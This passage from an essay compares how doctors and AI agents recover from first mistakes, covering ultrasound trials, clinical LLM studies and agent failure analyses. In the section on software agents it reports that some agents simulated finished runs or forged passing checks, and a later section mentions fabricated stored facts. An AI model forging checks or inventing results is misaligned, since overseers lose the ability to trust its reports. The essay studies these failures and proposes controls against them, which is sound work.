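The final diagnosis is also an imperfect standard. If ward doctors accept a diagnosis more readily because it comes with a scan, the earlier and final diagnoses will agree more often, even when both are wrong. Some of the 94.4% agreement could therefore result from diagnostic momentum.

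### A randomised trial with a different result

*Point-of-care ultrasound of the heart and lungs in patients with respiratory failure* (Riishede, Lassen and colleagues, 2021) avoided most of these problems. Investigators in ten Danish emergency departments scanned every patient in the trial, but a random draw determined whether the treating doctor saw the result. Four hours after admission, the working diagnosis agreed with the final one in 79% of the 106 patients whose doctors saw the scan and in 77% of the 105 whose doctors did not.

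The trial ended early, well short of the 288 patients planned. The published percentages give a confidence interval for the difference of about 9 points worse to 13 points better, so a modest benefit is still possible. A gain of 42 points, as in the Swiss study, looks very unlikely for patients like those in the Danish trial, although they were less ill than the Swiss patients.

The scans may have changed so few diagnoses for several reasons. Doctors in both groups could already order X-rays, blood tests and CT scans. Some common lung diseases, such as asthma, can also leave the ultrasound looking normal. And the doctors had to name a diagnosis before they saw the scan. This was a sensible way to keep the groups comparable, but it may have made the doctors less willing to change their minds. Kourtidis and colleagues suspected the same effect in their experiments with lists.

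Yet 79% of the patients whose doctors saw the scan received appropriate treatment within four hours, compared with 66% of the others. More of them also left hospital within a day (40% against 24%). A doctor who already suspects fluid on the lungs may treat it sooner after seeing it on the scan, without changing the diagnosis.

*Point-of-care ultrasound improves clinical outcomes in patients with acute onset dyspnea* (Szabó, Szigetváry and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies of breathless patients, including the Marseille and Danish ones. Doctors using ultrasound reached a diagnosis about an hour sooner, though results varied enormously between studies. The odds of appropriate treatment were 2.3 times as high, which would raise a rate of 66% to about 82%. Ultrasound had no significant effect on deaths.

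This evidence doesn't directly show whether new evidence does more than renewed thinking, because the doctors without ultrasound didn't spend the same few minutes reconsidering the case and often had other new evidence instead. A fair comparison would randomly assign patients to usual care, a diagnostic time-out or a scan. For now, we can say only that reconsidering written cases has produced small gains at most, while ultrasound has fairly consistently improved treatment.

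### Learning the final diagnosis

Doctors can also get new evidence about their own judgement by learning what happened to patients they handed over. This comes too late for those patients, but it could show an emergency doctor which of her diagnoses her colleagues tend to overturn. The junior doctors in the Swiss programme received narrower feedback from their seniors, who checked how they had read the scans.

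This kind of feedback has the same weakness as research based on discharge diagnoses. If a wrong diagnosis lasts until the patient goes home, the doctor who first made it will hear that she was right, and may trust a similar guess more next time. A hospital could reduce the problem by also reporting later admissions and autopsies. In the heart-failure case, the autopsy revealed tuberculosis.

### Why software agents recover more often

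How often agents recover from a first mistake depends greatly on the kind of task. In the TRAVERSE study, Rahman and colleagues found that agents repairing software overlooked the mistake in their own reasoning 76% of the time but solved the task in 72% of cases. Agents doing computer-use tasks in a terminal usually noticed the mistake but solved the task in only 19% of cases. Terminal runs made up about three-quarters of the runs with a first mistake, so the overall recovery rate of 30.5% mostly reflects those runs.

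Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. When an agent breaks a program, a failing test can reveal the problem even if the agent had not flagged one, and a passing test can confirm the repair. On this account, terminal agents often detect that something is wrong but have no reliable way to check whether they have fixed it.

Their figures fit this explanation, since within each kind of task, agents that noticed their mistake recovered at about the same rate as agents that didn't. Noticing a mistake appears to make recovery less likely when all the runs are pooled, but only because most of the noticing happened in the terminal, where agents rarely recovered anyway.

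But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the terminal tasks may also have been harder, or their mistakes harder to undo. Terminals also return plenty of error messages, so the amount of feedback can't fully explain the difference. The difference may depend on whether the feedback shows what a correct result looks like. Researchers could check this by giving the same agents the same software repairs with and without the tests.

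Feedback also helps little if the agent can produce it itself. Rahman and colleagues found agents that simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks without automatic checks. A forged check looks like new evidence to anyone reading the record, but it contains only the agent's own claim.

### Models that stop asking

An agent often gets tests only if it asks for them. Two studies put language models in the position of a doctor who has to request each piece of information.

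In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) modelled their test on the oral exams that medical students take. After reading a short introduction, the model questions and examines a simulated patient and gives a provisional diagnosis. It then orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. In a separate condition, it receives the whole case at once. The table shows how often each model's first choice was right.

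| Model | Before ordering tests | After ordering tests | Given the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 61% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 21% | 47% |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta | 10% | 16% | 60% |

The tests the models chose raised their accuracy a good deal, and the information they hadn't asked for would have raised it much further. These models are all from 2025, so the exact rates are out of date.

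The last column probably exaggerates how much a model loses by not asking. The cases came from published reports, which the models may have seen in training. The reports also include the tests the original doctors thought worth ordering. The mere mention of a rare genetic test is a strong hint, and a model that has to ask for everything doesn't get that hint.

A language model sorted the failures by cause, attributing 348 to poor hypotheses (failing to consider the right disease), 291 to premature closure (stopping too early) and 90 to inadequate investigations. The first two causes are hard to separate, since a model that never considers a disease has no reason to order the test for it.

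The models also tended to become more confident in any diagnosis they kept after the tests, whether or not it was right. Chiu and colleagues call this a form of confirmation bias. It also resembles diagnostic momentum, but the models had received new results, some of which may have pointed to the wrong disease. To show that this was momentum, the researchers would have had to work out how much confidence the results justified.

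*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) tested 32 models, most of them newer, on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first clinic visit to the detailed genetic results that determine treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall.

Models made fewer requests as the case went on, averaging 7.5 in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where they often missed the genetic results. Yet most models whose reasoning was visible wrote longer reasoning in the last round than in the first, and it scored slightly higher for quality.

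Models that obtained more of the information were more accurate (correlation 0.69). This doesn't prove that asking for more would have helped any particular model, because a stronger model may be better at both choosing and interpreting tests.

The study's evidence that models cling to a first diagnosis is weaker. In 323 cases, a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of these (65.6%) its diagnosis still wasn't fully right in the last round. But the last round required a more precise answer. In one case, models first identified a bone marrow disorder, correctly updated this to acute leukaemia when the evidence changed, and still got only partial credit because they didn't name the exact subtype. Half of the diagnoses that were fully right at first also lost credit by the end, mostly because they lacked this kind of detail. The share of completely wrong diagnoses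 fell from 17.0% to 11.6%.

Some models recovered well. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Stopping early therefore doesn't seem unavoidable for language models.

### Evidence that is already in the record

Looking for new evidence is the wrong remedy if the agent already has what it needs. Wang and colleagues traced mistakes through 95 failed runs and found that contrary evidence often went unused. They also asked which controls could have caught each mistake. A control counted if it would have detected the problem and could have acted on the part of the system where the problem lay. The table shows the five controls that covered the most runs. Several controls could count for the same run, but only one could be the most direct.

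| Control | What it does | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads the evidence the agent didn't use | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task terms fixed at the start | Record the goal, the limits and what counts as finished | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Re-checking beliefs | Compares a belief with the actual state of the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
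| Stopping rule | Ends or escalates a run that is making no progress | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded sources | Requires a source for every stored claim | 36 (38%) | 20 |

By this count, rereading the old evidence could have caught more failures than checking the environment again. This favours renewed thinking, provided that somebody else does it. The other controls suit particular mistakes. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task, and a fixed record of the original request would have exposed this. A rule against storing claims without a source would have caught many of the fabricated facts.

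Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, and the restored agent would have followed them again. Restoring an earlier state also requires a separate way to detect the mistake first.

Claude made these judgements after the fact from the records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. A judge with access to the evidence might still have missed it, as the judges in TRAVERSE often missed the first mistake, and the agent might have ignored the warning. Because the sample contained only failed runs, it can't show how often each control would have interrupted work that was going well.

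### A test that could prove the hypothesis wrong

A new observation helps only if its result depends on whether the belief is true. Suppose again that a doctor is 60% confident in disease A, and that the only alternative is disease B. She can choose between two tests. If a test is positive in a share *a* of patients with A and a share *b* of patients with B, a positive result changes her confidence in A to

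0.6*a* / (0.6*a* + 0.4*b*).

For a negative result, she replaces *a* and *b* with 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*.

| Test | Positive with A | Positive with B | Confidence in A after a positive result | Confidence in A after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 80% | 63% | 43% |
| Second | 90% | 10% | 93% | 14% |

Both tests are positive in 90% of patients with A, so she can tell them apart only by asking what she should see if the patient doesn't have A. In the heart-failure case, repeating the pro-BNP blood test would probably have been like the first test, since whatever had raised the level before would probably have raised it again. The heart scan was more like the second test.

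The agent that thought it lacked permission to create a shared folder made a similar mistake. It kept getting the message that sudo was missing, which would have appeared whether or not it had permission. If its belief was false, its earlier command might have worked and the folder might already exist. Listing the directory would have shown that the folder existed.

An agent could turn this into a short routine:

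1. Write down the working hypothesis and at least one rival, such as "the fault is in this function" and "the function receives bad data".
2. Before running a test, write down what each would predict. If the function is at fault, its input should be correct. If the rival is right, the input should already be wrong.
3. If both predict the same result, choose another test.
4. Run the test. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, drop it and revisit every step that relied on it.

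The second step makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The fourth step is easy to neglect. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents usually responded to a flagged problem by changing their next action but keeping the belief behind it.

The routine can fail if the true explanation isn't among the hypotheses being compared, because a test that distinguishes between two wrong ones may seem to confirm one of them. Some tests also cost too much or do damage, so an agent shouldn't, for example, delete a directory to find out whether it matters.

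Something also has to prompt the test. Physicians who saw a heart-failure label tested for clots about a third less often, and checklists didn't lead the students in Berlin to open more tests. An agent's surrounding program could require a discriminating test at fixed points, such as before the first edit or before a handoff, even when the agent was confident.
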